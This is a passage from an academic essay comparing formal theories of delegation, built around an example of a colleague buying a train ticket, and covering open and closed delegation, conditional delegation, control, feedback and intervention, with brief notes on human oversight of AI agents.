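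One could defend F by describing the action more narrowly. Longin and Nguyen say that a car's owner permits the mechanic to repair it "in his shoes". One might likewise say that Anna permits Bruno to buy the ticket in her place, which he could not do before she asked. But if acting in her place means acting with her authority, the description already includes her permission. F would then hold for almost any request to do something for someone else, and would no longer distinguish delegation from an ordinary request.

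Another defence is that the request changes something between Anna and Bruno even when it makes no difference to anyone else. If he had bought the ticket without asking her, she could have refused to pay him back, but after the request she cannot properly refuse. This is a plausible account of what he gains, but the formula cannot express it, because Longin and Nguyen's operator for obligation does not specify to whom an obligation is owed. Under that operator, the purchase from the machine was already permitted before the request.

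Repeated requests raise a further difficulty. Suppose the owner tells the mechanic that he may repair anything he finds wrong with the car from now on. When the owner later asks him to replace the brakes, the mechanic already has permission, so the owner is not delegating the job. Similarly, suppose the company appoints Bruno as travel officer, with both the permission and the duty to buy everyone's tickets. Anna cannot delegate her ticket to him by request, because nothing forbids him to buy it, and her manager cannot delegate it to him by order, because he already has the obligation. Longin and Nguyen could answer that the task had already been delegated in both cases. That is reasonable for the travel officer, but less convincing for the mechanic, who had only a general permission and had not yet been asked to do anything.

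The conditions for requests and orders also differ in a way that seems arbitrary. F, which covers requests, requires an earlier prohibition, whereas F′, which covers orders, requires only that there was no earlier obligation. If Bruno was always free to buy the ticket from the machine, an order from Anna's manager to buy it can still be delegation, but a request from Anna that he agrees to is not.

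A better condition would require the exchange to create some new permission, obligation or commitment. The purchase from the machine would then count, because Bruno commits himself by agreeing. But delegation by request would also require acceptance whenever the contractor already has permission, and Longin and Nguyen do not require it. In those cases, the revised account would come close to Castelfranchi and Falcone's strict delegation.

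### Basic and institutional delegation

Castelfranchi can accept much of Longin and Nguyen's account without giving up the broad notion of delegation, because he separates basic delegation from institutional delegation, in which the client also empowers the contractor. On this view, their account describes part of institutional delegation. Their condition A supports him, since it makes reliance the first ingredient of delegation.

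Other writers also mean the institutional kind of delegation. Pacheco and Santos (2004), in *Delegation in a Role-Based Organization*, use the word for interactions in which one agent transfers obligations or permissions to another. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility, which can happen through a military command or through asking a colleague to cover a lecture.

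The distinction also allows for requests between friends. Castelfranchi's stronger forms of delegation include cases where the client assigns part of a plan by asking for help and the contractor accepts. Anna's request that Bruno use the ticket machine is delegation of this kind, whether or not it gives him any new permission. She needs his agreement but doesn't need authority over him.

It is less clear that institutional delegation always contains the basic kind. Norman and Reed point out that a teacher may reasonably delegate a task to students she does not believe are competent to complete it. She transfers responsibility for the task to them, but she does not rely on them to finish it. Similarly, a company might authorise Bruno to sign for travel expenses in an emergency, even though nobody's plan depends on his doing so. If these are delegations, an institution can delegate without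 relying on the contractor for the task, and institutional delegation is not simply basic delegation with further conditions added.

Castelfranchi could reply that the client is relying on the contractor for something else. The teacher may be counting on the students to try and to learn from trying, and the company may be counting on Bruno to be available. This is plausible in both cases, but then the task the client relies on the contractor to do is different from the task it transfers responsibility for. It seems safer to treat reliance and the transfer of authority or responsibility as two relations that often occur together but can each occur alone.

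### What depends on the answer

The two accounts classify several versions of the ticket case differently:

| Case | Castelfranchi and Falcone | Longin and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|
| Anna silently counts on Bruno's monthly purchase | Weak delegation | Reliance without delegation |
| She leaves the invitation by the printer for him to find | Mild delegation | No delegation, because she does not intend to communicate her reliance |
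| She asks him to use the ticket machine and his own money, and he agrees | Strict delegation | No delegation by request, because he already had permission |
| She asks him to pay with her bank card, and he agrees | Strict delegation | Delegation by request |
| Her manager orders him to buy the ticket, and he privately decides not to | No contract | Delegation by order |

The disagreement about the silent case is mostly about wording. Longin and Nguyen call Anna's attitude reliance, while Castelfranchi and Falcone call it weak delegation. Both accounts allow that Anna will be without a ticket if Bruno changes his habit, and neither implies that he owes her one. Likewise, calling the invitation by the printer mild delegation or covert influence does not change what either person believes, wants or has a right to expect.

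The broad use helps someone find where a plan may fail, because it puts all the actions Anna relies on under one heading, including those whose agents know nothing about her. An account limited to communicative acts would need a separate term for the calendar case, in which she is most exposed because Bruno has no reason to warn her. But unless the writer includes Castelfranchi and Falcone's adjectives, readers may take "delegation" in its everyday sense and assume that Bruno has accepted a responsibility.

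The other rows involve more than vocabulary. When Bruno uses Anna's bank card, it matters whether she had the authority to let him, and a theory of beliefs, goals and commitments does not determine whether she did. When he uses his own money, it matters that he gave his word, and a theory of permission does not explain why. In the case of the order, he can have an obligation he does not intend to meet, so the obligation and the intention need separate descriptions. An adequate account has to include reliance, commitment and authority, because any one of them can exist between Anna and Bruno without the other two.

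The choice of definition also affects Castelfranchi and Falcone's claim that an agent's autonomy should follow from the kind and level of delegation it receives. A manager's order or Anna's request can set how much Bruno may decide, and giving him Anna's card can let him do things he could not do before. In the silent case, Anna gives him neither instruction nor permission, so her delegation does not affect how much he may decide.

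## How fully the task is specified: actions, results and plans

When Anna asks Bruno for help, how much he has to decide depends partly on what she asks for. She might name a train and a seat, or tell him only that she has to be in Turin before 10:00. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, both requests delegate a task τ = (α, g), an action and the result it should produce, but they differ in how much of the pair Anna specifies.

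### Delegating an action and delegating a result

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat a task as an action paired with its result. They assume that delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and that delegating a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, which the client may not know.

The first assumption is hard to refute because it requires so little. Suppose Anna asks Bruno to press an unmarked button on the ticket machine just to see what happens. Even then, there is a result: Bruno has pressed the button, and Falcone and Castelfranchi count the execution of an action among its relevant results. But the assumption doesn't identify the result Anna cares about. When Bruno buys a ticket, Anna has a ticket, the company has a bill, and Anna may get to Turin. She may have delegated only the first of these.

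When Anna tells Bruno only to get her to Turin, she relies on him to do some action that has that result, so the α in the second assumption is a placeholder until he chooses one. The assumption can't mean that she unknowingly delegates a particular action, such as buying a ticket for the 6:40, because Bruno could choose the 7:15 instead without neglecting anything she delegated.

Some results also require no action. Suppose Anna already has a booking and asks Bruno, who manages the travel account, to make sure she still has it on Thursday. If nobody else touches the booking, he only has to leave it alone. The assumption then holds only if refraining counts as an action.

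### When the contractor has failed

Suppose Anna asks for a second-class ticket on the 6:40. Bruno buys it, and in the evening the railway cancels the train. He has performed the action, but whether he has achieved the task depends on the goal g. He has succeeded if g is that Anna has a ticket for the 6:40, but not if g is that she has a ticket that gets her to Turin before 10:00. Her request fits either goal.

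The two readings also differ over what Bruno should do next. If Anna delegated only the purchase, his commitment ended when he paid. If she delegated having a ticket that gets her there in time, he has to change the ticket, provided the 7:15 is still running. On this second reading, if the railway had cancelled the train before he paid, he could not have completed both parts of the task, because the action Anna named would no longer have produced the result she wanted.

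Suppose the booking site is down, so Bruno arranges a lift and Anna reaches Turin in a colleague's car. If she had told him to get her to Turin by 10:00, he has done what she delegated. If she had asked him to buy a ticket, he has achieved the wider goal that the ticket was meant to serve, but he has not done the task. Even so, Anna may be happy with the lift, and Bruno may have been right to arrange it.

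If Bruno forgot about the trip and a neighbour happened to offer Anna a lift, she would still arrive on time, but he could not take credit. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions, her goal was to achieve the task through him, and she did not. She could complain that he forgot, even though it did her no harm. If she had accepted the lift first and told him not to bother, he would have had no reason to buy a ticket and would not have failed.

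Whether Bruno has failed therefore depends on what Anna delegated and what he contributed. The action–result pair helps establish what she delegated, if someone specifies which result belongs in it, but it doesn't account for luck.

### Norman and Reed's two kinds of responsibility

In their logic of delegation, Norman and Reed do not require a pair. They build on the philosopher Charles Hamblin's work on imperatives, which separates states of the world from the events that lead from one state to the next. Their logic accordingly has two operators, written here with g for a state and B for Bruno:

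S_B g: B is responsible for achieving the state g

T_B α: B is responsible for the execution of the action α

A client can delegate an act without referring to its outcome, or an outcome without specifying the means. Norman and Reed accept that a client may want to tie the two together, but they see no need to make this part of the definition. Castelfranchi and Falcone pair an action with a result, but the action can be almost unspecified and the result can be merely that the action took place, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Norman and Reed's notation is still clearer in the case of the cancelled train, because Anna can state directly whether she is delegating the purchase or the outcome.

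Being responsible for an action does not mean performing it. Norman and Reed write α^B when B performs α personally, and they also allow responsibility for something's not happening. This gives six kinds of responsibility:

| What Bruno is responsible for | Making it so | Keeping it from being so |
|---|---|---|
| His own action | He buys the ticket himself: T_B α^B | He does not cancel the booking himself: T_B ¬α^B |
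| An action by anyone | Somebody buys the ticket: T_B α | Nobody cancels the booking: T_B ¬α |
| A state | Anna has a ticket: S_B g | Anna does not have a seat on the slow train: S_B ¬g |

If Anna asks Bruno not to cancel her existing booking, he only has to refrain from cancelling it. If she asks him to make sure she still has it on Thursday, he is responsible for a state. This may also require no work, but he has to act if someone else cancels the booking.

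"Responsible" has an unusual meaning here, because both operators imply success:

S_B g → g

T_B α → α

Bruno can be responsible for Anna's having a valid ticket only if she has one. S_B g therefore means roughly that he secured the ticket, and it cannot be used to blame him when she has none. After the railway cancels the train, S_B g is false when g is her having a ticket that gets her to Turin in time, although T_B α is still true when α is the purchase.

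Norman and Reed deliberately provide no rule for inferring responsibility for an action's effects from responsibility for the action. Following Hamblin, they distinguish logical from physical possibility, and they consider a logical law connecting actions with their consequences too strong. It is logically possible to buy a ticket and still be unable to travel, so the connection has to come from a separate model of causes. In their example of a plane crash inquiry, investigators need to know how the design, the testing and the accident were causally connected before they can conclude that the manufacturers failed to provide a safe aircraft, and a logic of delegation cannot establish those connections.

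### How an imperative creates an obligation

Norman and Reed also describe the steps by which a request or command, which they call an imperative, gives someone an obligation. In their example, an agent has to submit a report, has no resources to do it and has authority over another agent who could. Applied to Anna and Bruno, with Anna as A, the steps are as follows:

1. Anna wants to be responsible for the purchase, T_A α.
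2. She issues the imperative T_B α !A, which tells Bruno to see to it that someone buys the ticket.
3. If the context is right, for instance because both know that she has authority over him, the imperative creates a social commitment from Bruno to Anna.
4. The commitment obliges Bruno to form a strategy for getting the ticket bought.
5. If he satisfies the imperative in the right way, S_A T_B α becomes true: Anna is responsible for Bruno's being responsible for the purchase.

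Because responsibility implies success, T_B α follows from the last formula, so Bruno is responsible for the purchase. T_A α also follows, so Anna has got what she wanted in the first step. This depends on an axiom that Norman and Reed take from the legal maxim that someone who acts through another acts himself. They adopt the same principle for states, so S_A S_B g implies S_A g.

Under the axioms, a delegator's responsibility depends on whether she names an action or only a result. Suppose Anna tells Bruno only to make sure she has a ticket, and he gets a cheap one by using a colleague's discount card without permission. Anna is responsible for having the ticket, but no axiom makes her responsible for the misuse of the card, because the logic doesn't connect the result with the action Bruno chose. If she had told him to use the card, she would be responsible for that too. This is plausible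 as long as there were honest ways to get a ticket. But a client who demands a result she knows nobody can achieve honestly should bear some responsibility for how it is achieved, and showing that she knew this requires the model of causes that Norman and Reed leave out.

They do discuss a client-like figure who makes someone else's wrongdoing possible. In their example, a mental health consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. With F for "at some point in a possible future", Norman and Reed accept the first of these principles and advise against the second:

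S_A F S_B g → S_A F g

S_A F S_B g → F S_A g

By the first, the consultant is responsible for the possibility of the murder, which could support a charge of negligence. By the second, the consultant could be directly responsible for the murder. Similarly, if Anna gives Bruno a free hand, she may have to answer for trusting him with the task without being responsible for everything he does.

Hamblin calls satisfying an imperative in the "right way" whole-hearted satisfaction. Suppose Anna orders Bruno to get her to Turin, but a neighbour gives her a lift there while Bruno does nothing. Her order is satisfied only "extensionally", meaning that what she ordered has come about. To satisfy it whole-heartedly, Bruno must at every moment after the order have at least one strategy for fulfilling it and act on such a strategy. The neighbour's lift doesn't count, since Anna would have arrived whatever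 Bruno did. Bruno also can't forget the trip after buying the ticket if a cancellation would require him to act again.

Under the formal definition, a strategy counts only if the order is fulfilled in every possible world in which Bruno follows it. If the railway might cancel every train that morning, he may have no strategy that counts for a result such as Anna's being in Turin, however conscientious he is. Norman and Reed quote Hamblin's observation that we sometimes say of a person who failed that he "did everything he could". But they treat whole-hearted satisfaction as implying responsibility, which implies success, so a contractor who does his best and fails has not satisfied the order whole-heartedly. The logic would need a further notion, such as reasonable effort, to distinguish him from one who didn't try.

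### From closed to open delegation

Whether a client specifies an action or a result is only part of how fully it specifies a task. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the task can be completely specified, minimally specified or anything in between. In closed delegation, which they also call "pure executive" delegation, the client believes it is delegating a completely specified task and expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. In open delegation, the client believes it is leaving part of the task unspecified. It may delegate a complex or abstract action whose details the contractor has to work out, or only a result. (They also call an order such as "do it if it is the case" open, because the contractor decides when to act.)

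Four versions of Anna's request lie at different points on this scale:

| What Anna tells Bruno | What she specifies | What she leaves to him |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy seat 12 in coach 4 on the 6:40, from the machine downstairs, with the company card." | The whole purchase, as far as she can see | Carrying it out |
| "Buy me a ticket for the 6:40." | The kind of action and the train | The seat, the fare and where to buy the ticket |
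| "Buy me a train ticket that gets me to Turin before ten." | The kind of action and the result | The train as well |
| "Make sure I'm in Turin before ten." | The result | How she travels at all |

The first request is closed, at least from Anna's point of view, and the second is slightly open. The third delegates an abstract action, since there are many ways to buy a suitable ticket, and the fourth delegates only a result.

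In the fourth request, Anna no longer specifies the action, and she replaces the result in the third, having a ticket, with a later one, being in Turin. She could have left the action open but kept the original result by telling Bruno to make sure she has a suitable ticket. He could then give her one he no longer needs, but he would not have to work out how she gets to the station, as he would if she delegated her arrival. A client can therefore leave more to the contractor by saying less about the action or by delegating a larger part of the plan.

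*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which cites the 1998 theory, separates these two possibilities in its framework for delegation between people and AI systems. Its dimensions include granularity, which is how fine or coarse the requested objectives are, and autonomy, which ranges from full freedom in pursuing the tasks to detailed instructions. A contractor with a coarse objective may have to divide it into smaller tasks. Anna could hand over the entire trip with a rule for every stage, or hand over only the purchase and let Bruno handle it as he likes.

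The distinction between actions and results differs from the one between closed and open delegation. Norman and Reed say that delegating a state can leave the method unspecified, whereas delegating an action does not. This is true of an action as specific as Anna's first request, but "buy me a train ticket" is also an action and leaves the method open. A result can also be so specific that only one method achieves it, such as having Anna's name on the booking for a particular seat that only the railway's website sells.

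Norman and Reed use their distinction to criticise Pacheco and Santos, who require the client to hand over all the resources for the task, because a client can do this only if it knows which resources the contractor will use. The criticism is sound, and it applies equally to abstract actions. If Anna doesn't know whether Bruno will use a website, a machine or a travel agent, she can't know whether to give him a password, some cash or a phone number.

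### Constraints and the contractor's own plan

Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, put the theory into software for unmanned aircraft that cooperate with one another and with human operators in emergencies. They add a third component to the task, written here with g for the result:

τ = (α, g, cons)

The new term, cons, stands for constraints on the plan, such as limits on time and resources. At one extreme, α is a single elementary action and g is its normal effect, so the contractor has little flexibility. At the other extreme, the client provides g without any plan, so the contractor has a great deal of flexibility.

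A client can also restrict the contractor by setting constraints. Anna might tell Bruno to get her to Turin before 10:00, spend no more than 40 euros and not make her leave home before 6:00. She has delegated a result without specifying a plan, but perhaps only one train meets all her conditions. The form of a request therefore doesn't reliably show how many options the contractor has.

Doherty and colleagues also formalise what happens when the contractor makes its own plan. They first define delegation for the closed case, in which the contractor commits itself to the client's α. In the open case, they replace α with the contractor's plan α′, and the original constraints with a new set, cons′:

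τ′ = (α′, g, cons′)

The result stays the same. The contractor must believe that g will be true after it carries out α′, and the client must agree that the plan is viable under the constraints. What this agreement involves depends on how much autonomy the client allows.

If Anna asks Bruno for any suitable ticket and he proposes the 7:15 for her approval, she can reject a train she would hate, but she also takes back some of the choice she delegated. If she left the choice to him because he knows which trains are running, she is hardly better able to judge his proposal than to choose a train herself. Her approval is most useful when she knows something he doesn't, such as that she can't reach the station before seven.

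Clients can also be vague about the result. If Anna asks for "a comfortable journey", Bruno has to decide what counts as comfortable as well as how to provide it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's two forms of open delegation, in which the client delegates either a result or an abstract action, don't quite describe this case, because the result itself is unclear. Tomašev and colleagues treat a task's subjectivity as a separate characteristic. They expect the contractor to need repeated feedback when success is largely a matter of preference, as in designing an attractive logo. Bruno may likewise have to show Anna a few options before either of them knows what she wants.

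### Why clients leave tasks open

Falcone and Castelfranchi give several reasons for open delegation. The client may prefer it, as when Anna knows how to choose a train but would rather spend the time on her talk. The client may also lack the know-how or skill, as when Anna can't understand the fare rules.

The reason Castelfranchi and Falcone consider most important is that the client doesn't know the current state of the world or how it is changing. Suppose there will be a strike on Thursday, and the railway will announce at five in the morning which trains are running. Anna writes to Bruno on Wednesday evening. Even if she were an expert on Italian railways, she could not name the right train, because nobody outside the railway knows it yet. Bruno, who will be at the station early, can read the departure board.

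She could still try to specify everything by listing alternatives: the 6:40, otherwise the 7:15, otherwise a coach. But she would have to foresee each problem and put the alternatives in the right order, and writing a long enough list would take more time than buying the ticket. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore say that full specification is often impossible or inconvenient. In their 2000 paper on conflicts, they connect this with the purpose of delegating, since a client that wants to use the contractor's local knowledge and ability to adapt cannot specify the task fully.

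That claim is conditional, and a client sometimes has no use for the contractor's knowledge. If Anna has just checked that seat 12 is free, she may want Bruno to buy exactly that seat before someone else does. Her reason for leaving a task open also affects how well she can judge the outcome. If she only wanted to save time, she can assess Bruno's choice of train as well as he can, but if she doesn't understand the fares, she may not notice that he overpaid. In the strike, she could judge his choice fairly only if she knew what the departure board showed when he made it.

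Open delegation requires more trust than closed delegation. For the first of her four requests, Anna has to trust Bruno to carry out instructions. For the last, she also has to trust him to find or build a plan, choose between plans, keep to the one he has chosen and obtain what he needs for it. These are meta-actions, or actions about other actions. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a client who delegates a practical action openly necessarily delegates some meta-actions too, at least finding a plan and applying it. Choosing between plans isn't always necessary. For example, Bruno has no choice to make if only one train reaches Turin before 10:00, though he still has to find it.

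They also acknowledge that the better the contractor is at solving problems and weighing alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to produce something other than what the client had in mind. This can help Anna during a strike but annoy her on an ordinary day when she just wants the 6:40.

### Whether any delegation is completely closed

Falcone and Castelfranchi go further and claim that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent at least has to monitor and adapt its actions while it performs them. Even if Anna dictates the seat, the machine and the card, she can't specify how Bruno should move his fingers or when he should press a button again on an unresponsive screen.

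This seems right as a description of action, but it uses "open" more broadly than the definition does. In closed delegation, the client expects the contractor only to execute elementary actions, and small adjustments are part of executing them. When Bruno presses a button twice, he isn't making any decision about the ticket that Anna left to him. If every adjustment made a delegation open, an alarm clock that corrects itself by radio signal would be working under open delegation, although it has nothing to decide.

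A better argument for the claim is that adjustments can turn into decisions without warning. Suppose the machine rejects the company card, or the railway has replaced coach 4 with one that has no seat 12. Bruno then has to decide whether to pay with his own card, take seat 14 or phone Anna. The delegation was closed in the sense that Anna thought she had specified everything, but it turned out to be open because her instructions didn't cover these problems. No finite list of instructions can rule this out, though for a routine purchase it may happen so rarely that she can ignore it.

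Whether a task is completely specified also depends on which actions are elementary, a term that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave undefined in their 1999 paper. For Bruno, who has bought tickets every month for years, "buy a ticket for the 6:40 on the travel account" may describe a single routine. A trainee given the same instruction would have to do some planning: find the booking site, get access to the account and work out which fare the company allows. After a few months, the trainee may be able to do it as routinely as Bruno does.

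The same issue is more explicit with the robotic aircraft of Doherty and colleagues. Each aircraft has to determine whether it can achieve a goal, either with stored actions or by using a planning system. Given the same goal, one aircraft could therefore use a stored action while another had to construct a plan.

We can reasonably call an action elementary for a contractor who can perform it without first working out how. Whether delegation is closed then depends on the contractor's abilities, but it isn't arbitrary, since one can find out what a particular contractor has to work out. This also explains why longer instructions don't always make a task more closed. Anna can leave out the website's address for Bruno, who knows it, while a trainee may need a page of instructions to have as little left to decide.

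Falcone and Castelfranchi's definitions are also relative to what each party believes. A delegation is closed from Anna's or Bruno's point of view if that person thinks Anna has specified everything. Anna may think that "use the travel account" is a complete instruction, while Bruno knows that the account offers four ways to pay. To call the delegation closed, one has to say for whom, and whether one means that this person believes everything is specified or that the contractor will in fact have nothing left to settle.

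### Plans that nobody knows in full

A client can also delegate only part of a plan, as Anna does when she asks Bruno for a ticket and plans the rest of the journey herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this partial delegation. The contractor may know nothing about the other parts of the plan. In open delegation, the client may know nothing about how the contractor does its part. When a delegation is both partial and open, the client and contractor can carry out a plan that neither knows completely.

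Suppose Anna asks Bruno only for a suitable ticket. She knows about the meeting, how she will get to the station and where she has to walk in Turin. Bruno knows that the direct trains are full, that he has booked a connection, and that he got the last seat by redeeming the company's loyalty points. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a truly distributed plan, because neither Anna nor Bruno knows all of it. Anna would know the whole plan if she had dictated every detail of the purchase, and Bruno would know it if she had told him about the entire trip and left all of it to him.

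They add that at least one agent will know each part. This is true of Anna and Bruno once he has bought the ticket, but while he is still looking for one, the details of his part don't exist yet. Even when each part is known, there may be no one who knows whether the parts fit together. If the connection leaves from a different station in their city, Anna may cycle to the wrong one even though both parts are sound. To prevent this, someone has to know where the train leaves from and where Anna is going to catch it, but nobody has to know the whole plan. Bruno could send her the name of the station.

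Such plans are flexible for the same reason that they are risky. If the connection no longer runs, Bruno can rearrange his part without explaining the loyalty points to Anna, as long as she still has a ticket that gets her there. She can move her first appointment in Turin without telling him. Each can rely on the result of the other's part, and they need to talk only when a change affects that result or something else the other depends on.

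### One specification, two readings

Client and contractor can also disagree about how much the client has specified. Falcone and Castelfranchi say this can happen when the two interpret the specification differently or read it at different levels of detail. Suppose Anna tells Bruno to book "the early train". She means the 6:40, which everyone on her floor calls the early train, and thinks she has left nothing to decide. Bruno sees three departures before eight, thinks the choice is his, and books the 7:15 because it is cheaper. Anna thinks he ignored a closed delegation, while Bruno thinks he made a sensible choice within an open one.

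The person doing the task can also read a request too narrowly. Anna asks Bruno for "a ticket for the 6:40", meaning that train only as an example, but he takes it as fixed. It is sold out, so he comes back with nothing, although she would have been happy with the 7:15. Anna thinks he has been obtuse, even though he believes he followed her instructions.

The misunderstanding affects whether they have a contract at all. Strict delegation requires Anna and Bruno to share mutual beliefs about the same task τ. If she means the 6:40 and he means any early train, they don't share those beliefs about a single τ, even though both were sincere. Yet most people would say that they had an agreement and misunderstood part of it. One could allow for this by counting only what both readings have in common, so that Bruno is committed at least to getting her some early train. He would then break his word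 on either reading if he booked nothing, whereas booking the 7:15 would leave them with a misunderstanding to sort out.

Differences in experience make such mismatches more likely. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a more experienced person can wrongly assume that a less experienced one knows something, and so under-specify a request. They have the same concern about AI systems that delegate tasks, and they worry that a contractor inclined to follow instructions will be reluctant to challenge a request. They want contractors to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough in context that they should question the client or ask a person to check.

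Bruno can't reasonably ask Anna about everything, because she would then be planning the purchase herself. But he can see from the timetable that "the early train" fits three departures, and a wrong guess could make her miss the meeting or lose an hour's sleep. Asking "the 6:40?" takes a few seconds. If the trains differed only in their numbers, he could pick one without asking, because any of them would suit her equally well.

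## Who decides when to act, who checks, and who may pass the task on

Even if Anna and Bruno agree on the 6:40, she may not have said when he should buy the ticket, who will check it, or whether he may pass the job to someone else. The pair τ = (α, g) consists of an action and a result, and Anna can specify both in detail without answering these questions. In her most detailed request, she specified the seat, the machine and the card, but Bruno could still have bought the ticket that afternoon or the next morning.

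### Deciding when to act

Suppose there may be a strike on Thursday. On Wednesday evening, Anna could leave Bruno either of these instructions:

- "If the railway's website shows at five that the 6:40 is cancelled, buy me a coach ticket."
- "If it's necessary, buy me a coach ticket."

Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss two forms of conditional delegation. In "if q, do it", the client fully specifies the condition q. In "if it is the case, do it", which they call open-conditional delegation, the client leaves the condition to the contractor. Here Bruno, the contractor, has to decide what would make a coach ticket necessary, such as a cancellation or a long delay, and then find out whether that has happened.

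With the first instruction, the contractor only has to find out whether q is true. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a form of delegation of control, because control, in their sense, includes checking whether some state of the world holds. They say the delegation isn't open, since the client has specified everything. But they add in a footnote that the contractor still has some discretion because it tests the condition by itself, and that the delegation is open if the test is a complex action that needs its own plan.

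These remarks are consistent if "everything" includes the way to test q. Bruno doesn't need to plan how to read one line on a website. Suppose instead that Anna writes, "If the strike is going to make the 6:40 more than half an hour late, buy me a coach ticket." This condition is just as definite, but nobody can look up the answer at five in the morning. Bruno has to find evidence, such as the union's announcement and what happened in the last strike, and decide how much is enough.

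Whether he should buy the coach ticket depends partly on how bad a mistake would be for Anna. If the ticket costs 20 euros and missing the meeting would be as bad for her as losing 400, he should buy it once he thinks the train has more than a one-in-twenty chance of being too late. If she hasn't told him how much the meeting matters, he has to guess that too.

If the client has set no condition for starting, the contractor can also choose when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this acting *motu proprio*, Latin for "on one's own initiative". The contractor picks the moment according to its surroundings and internal state, not at the client's direct and immediate command, and the client may not know when that will be. If Anna asks on Monday for a ticket by Wednesday night, Bruno may wait for a cheaper fare or a quiet half hour. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as another aspect of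 discretion and distinguish it from a second kind of initiative, helping without a request.

This kind of initiative requires the delegate to choose when to act. Bruno has it because he chooses when to buy the ticket. Anna's alarm clock rings without an immediate command, but it lacks this initiative because she chose six o'clock when she set it.

If Anna leaves the timing to him, she may not know what his silence means. If she has no ticket on Tuesday, he may be waiting for a better fare or may have forgotten. If she has no coach ticket on the morning of the strike, the trains may be running or he may have overslept. A deadline solves the first problem, and she can solve the second by asking him to write to her at five, whatever he finds.

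### Four ways to arrange a check

Falcone and Castelfranchi define control in their 1999 paper as an action that ascertains whether another action has succeeded, or whether someone has brought about or maintained a given state. Since control is itself an action, a client can delegate it along with the task or separately. Assuming for simplicity that only one agent does the checking, they list four possibilities:

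- **The contractor checks.** Bruno reads through the ticket before he sends it, and Anna doesn't verify it herself.
- **A third agent checks.** Anna asks the accounts department to look at it.
- **Nobody checks.** Anna gives up control and finds out at the station whether the ticket is valid.
- **The client checks.** Anna opens the ticket and compares the train and date with her diary.

The client does not have to state the choice. It may follow from the agents' roles or their past dealings with each other, as when the accounts department checks every purchase on the travel account.

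Anna never looks at the ticket in the first or third case, but Bruno's task differs between the two. If she has delegated the check to him and he forwards the ticket unread, he has neglected part of his task even if the ticket is correct. If nobody has to check, he has made a mistake only if he bought the wrong ticket.

Anna's reason for delegating may limit what she can check herself. She can read a date and a departure time, but if she asked Bruno because she doesn't understand the fare rules, she can't tell whether she is entitled to the discount he used. She could check the date and let the accounts department check the fare. Tomašev and colleagues would require this kind of division for AI agents. Under their rule, called contract-first decomposition, a client may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise has to divide it into parts until that is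 possible. This suits train tickets and computer code with automatic tests. It is less clear how it would work for Anna's "comfortable journey", since she could approve the seat, the temperature and the timetable separately and still have an uncomfortable trip. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people may disagree about subjective tasks even with precise criteria, and propose a procedure for settling disputes.

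Someone who delegates the check has to rely on the checker too. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) therefore argue in *Trust and control* that control requires additional trust, either in the controller or in the method. They also distinguish control meant to prevent mistakes or violations from control meant to prevent damage after one has occurred. Bruno may take more care because he knows that Anna will open the ticket, so the preventive kind requires him to expect a check. He need not know about the check for the corrective kind, but Anna has to be able to act on what she finds.

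### Feedback and intervention

In later work, including *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone divide control into these two parts. Feedback tells the client how the task is going, through the client's own monitoring or the contractor's reports. Intervention changes what happens next. They distinguish five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What changes | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
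| Stopping | The delegation ends | The meeting moves online, and Anna tells Bruno to drop the purchase |
| Substitution | The person who intervenes takes over some or all of the task | Anna buys the ticket herself |
| Correction | The task becomes a different one | She asks for a coach ticket instead of a train ticket |
| Specification or abstraction | The task becomes more or less constrained | She names the 7:15 after leaving the train open, or allows any early train after naming the 6:40 |
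| Repair | The task stays the same, with new actions added to make it succeed | She asks Bruno to get the travel account unlocked so that the purchase can go through |

The fourth kind directly changes how much Bruno may decide. Anna makes the delegation more closed when she names the train and more open when she allows any early train. Stopping the purchase is more drastic, but it doesn't show that she has lost confidence in his choices, since the meeting may have moved.

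The client can ask for feedback at set times or at particular stages of the work. Bruno could report every hour, or once he has chosen a train and again once he has paid. Anna can also decide to intervene at certain times or stages, whenever something seems wrong, or never. She can make the two choices separately, so she might read every report and never intervene. But she can hardly respond to a problem she hasn't heard about, so rare feedback also limits useful intervention.

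The timing of a report can matter more than the number of reports. Suppose that at 20:00 on Wednesday Bruno mistakenly buys a ticket for an afternoon train, and the railway allows exchanges until midnight. If Anna hears at 21:00, she can have him change it or do so herself. If the exchange takes ten minutes, even an accurate report at 23:55 is too late. She may find another way to reach Turin and decide not to rely on Bruno next month, but she can't adjust this delegation, because the purchase is complete and nobody can reverse it.

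If the ticket can't be exchanged, Bruno has to report after choosing the train and before paying for it, because even an immediate report after payment comes too late. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want AI agents to ask the user for confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. When monitoring reveals a failure, they would let the system reassign the work automatically if the failure is reversible, but have the system stop at once or refer the problem to a person if the task is irreversible and critical.

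Their proposal also describes feedback in more detail than the theory of delegation does. Client and contractor agree beforehand on how often the contractor will report. The client may monitor only the outcome, as when Anna looks at the finished ticket, or follow the process, as when she watches Bruno compare trains. Monitoring is direct if Anna asks Bruno how it is going and indirect if she looks for a charge on the travel account. If the contractor is software, the client may be able to inspect its reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs, although Tomašev and colleagues caution that the reasoning a language model writes out doesn't always match its internal state. For confidential work they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a contractor prove it did a computation correctly without revealing the data.

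Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them without proper attention. If Bruno asks Anna to confirm the train, the seat, the fare and the payment separately, she may have stopped reading by the time he reaches the payment. She would do better to confirm only the steps that she can judge and he can't undo.

### Passing the task on

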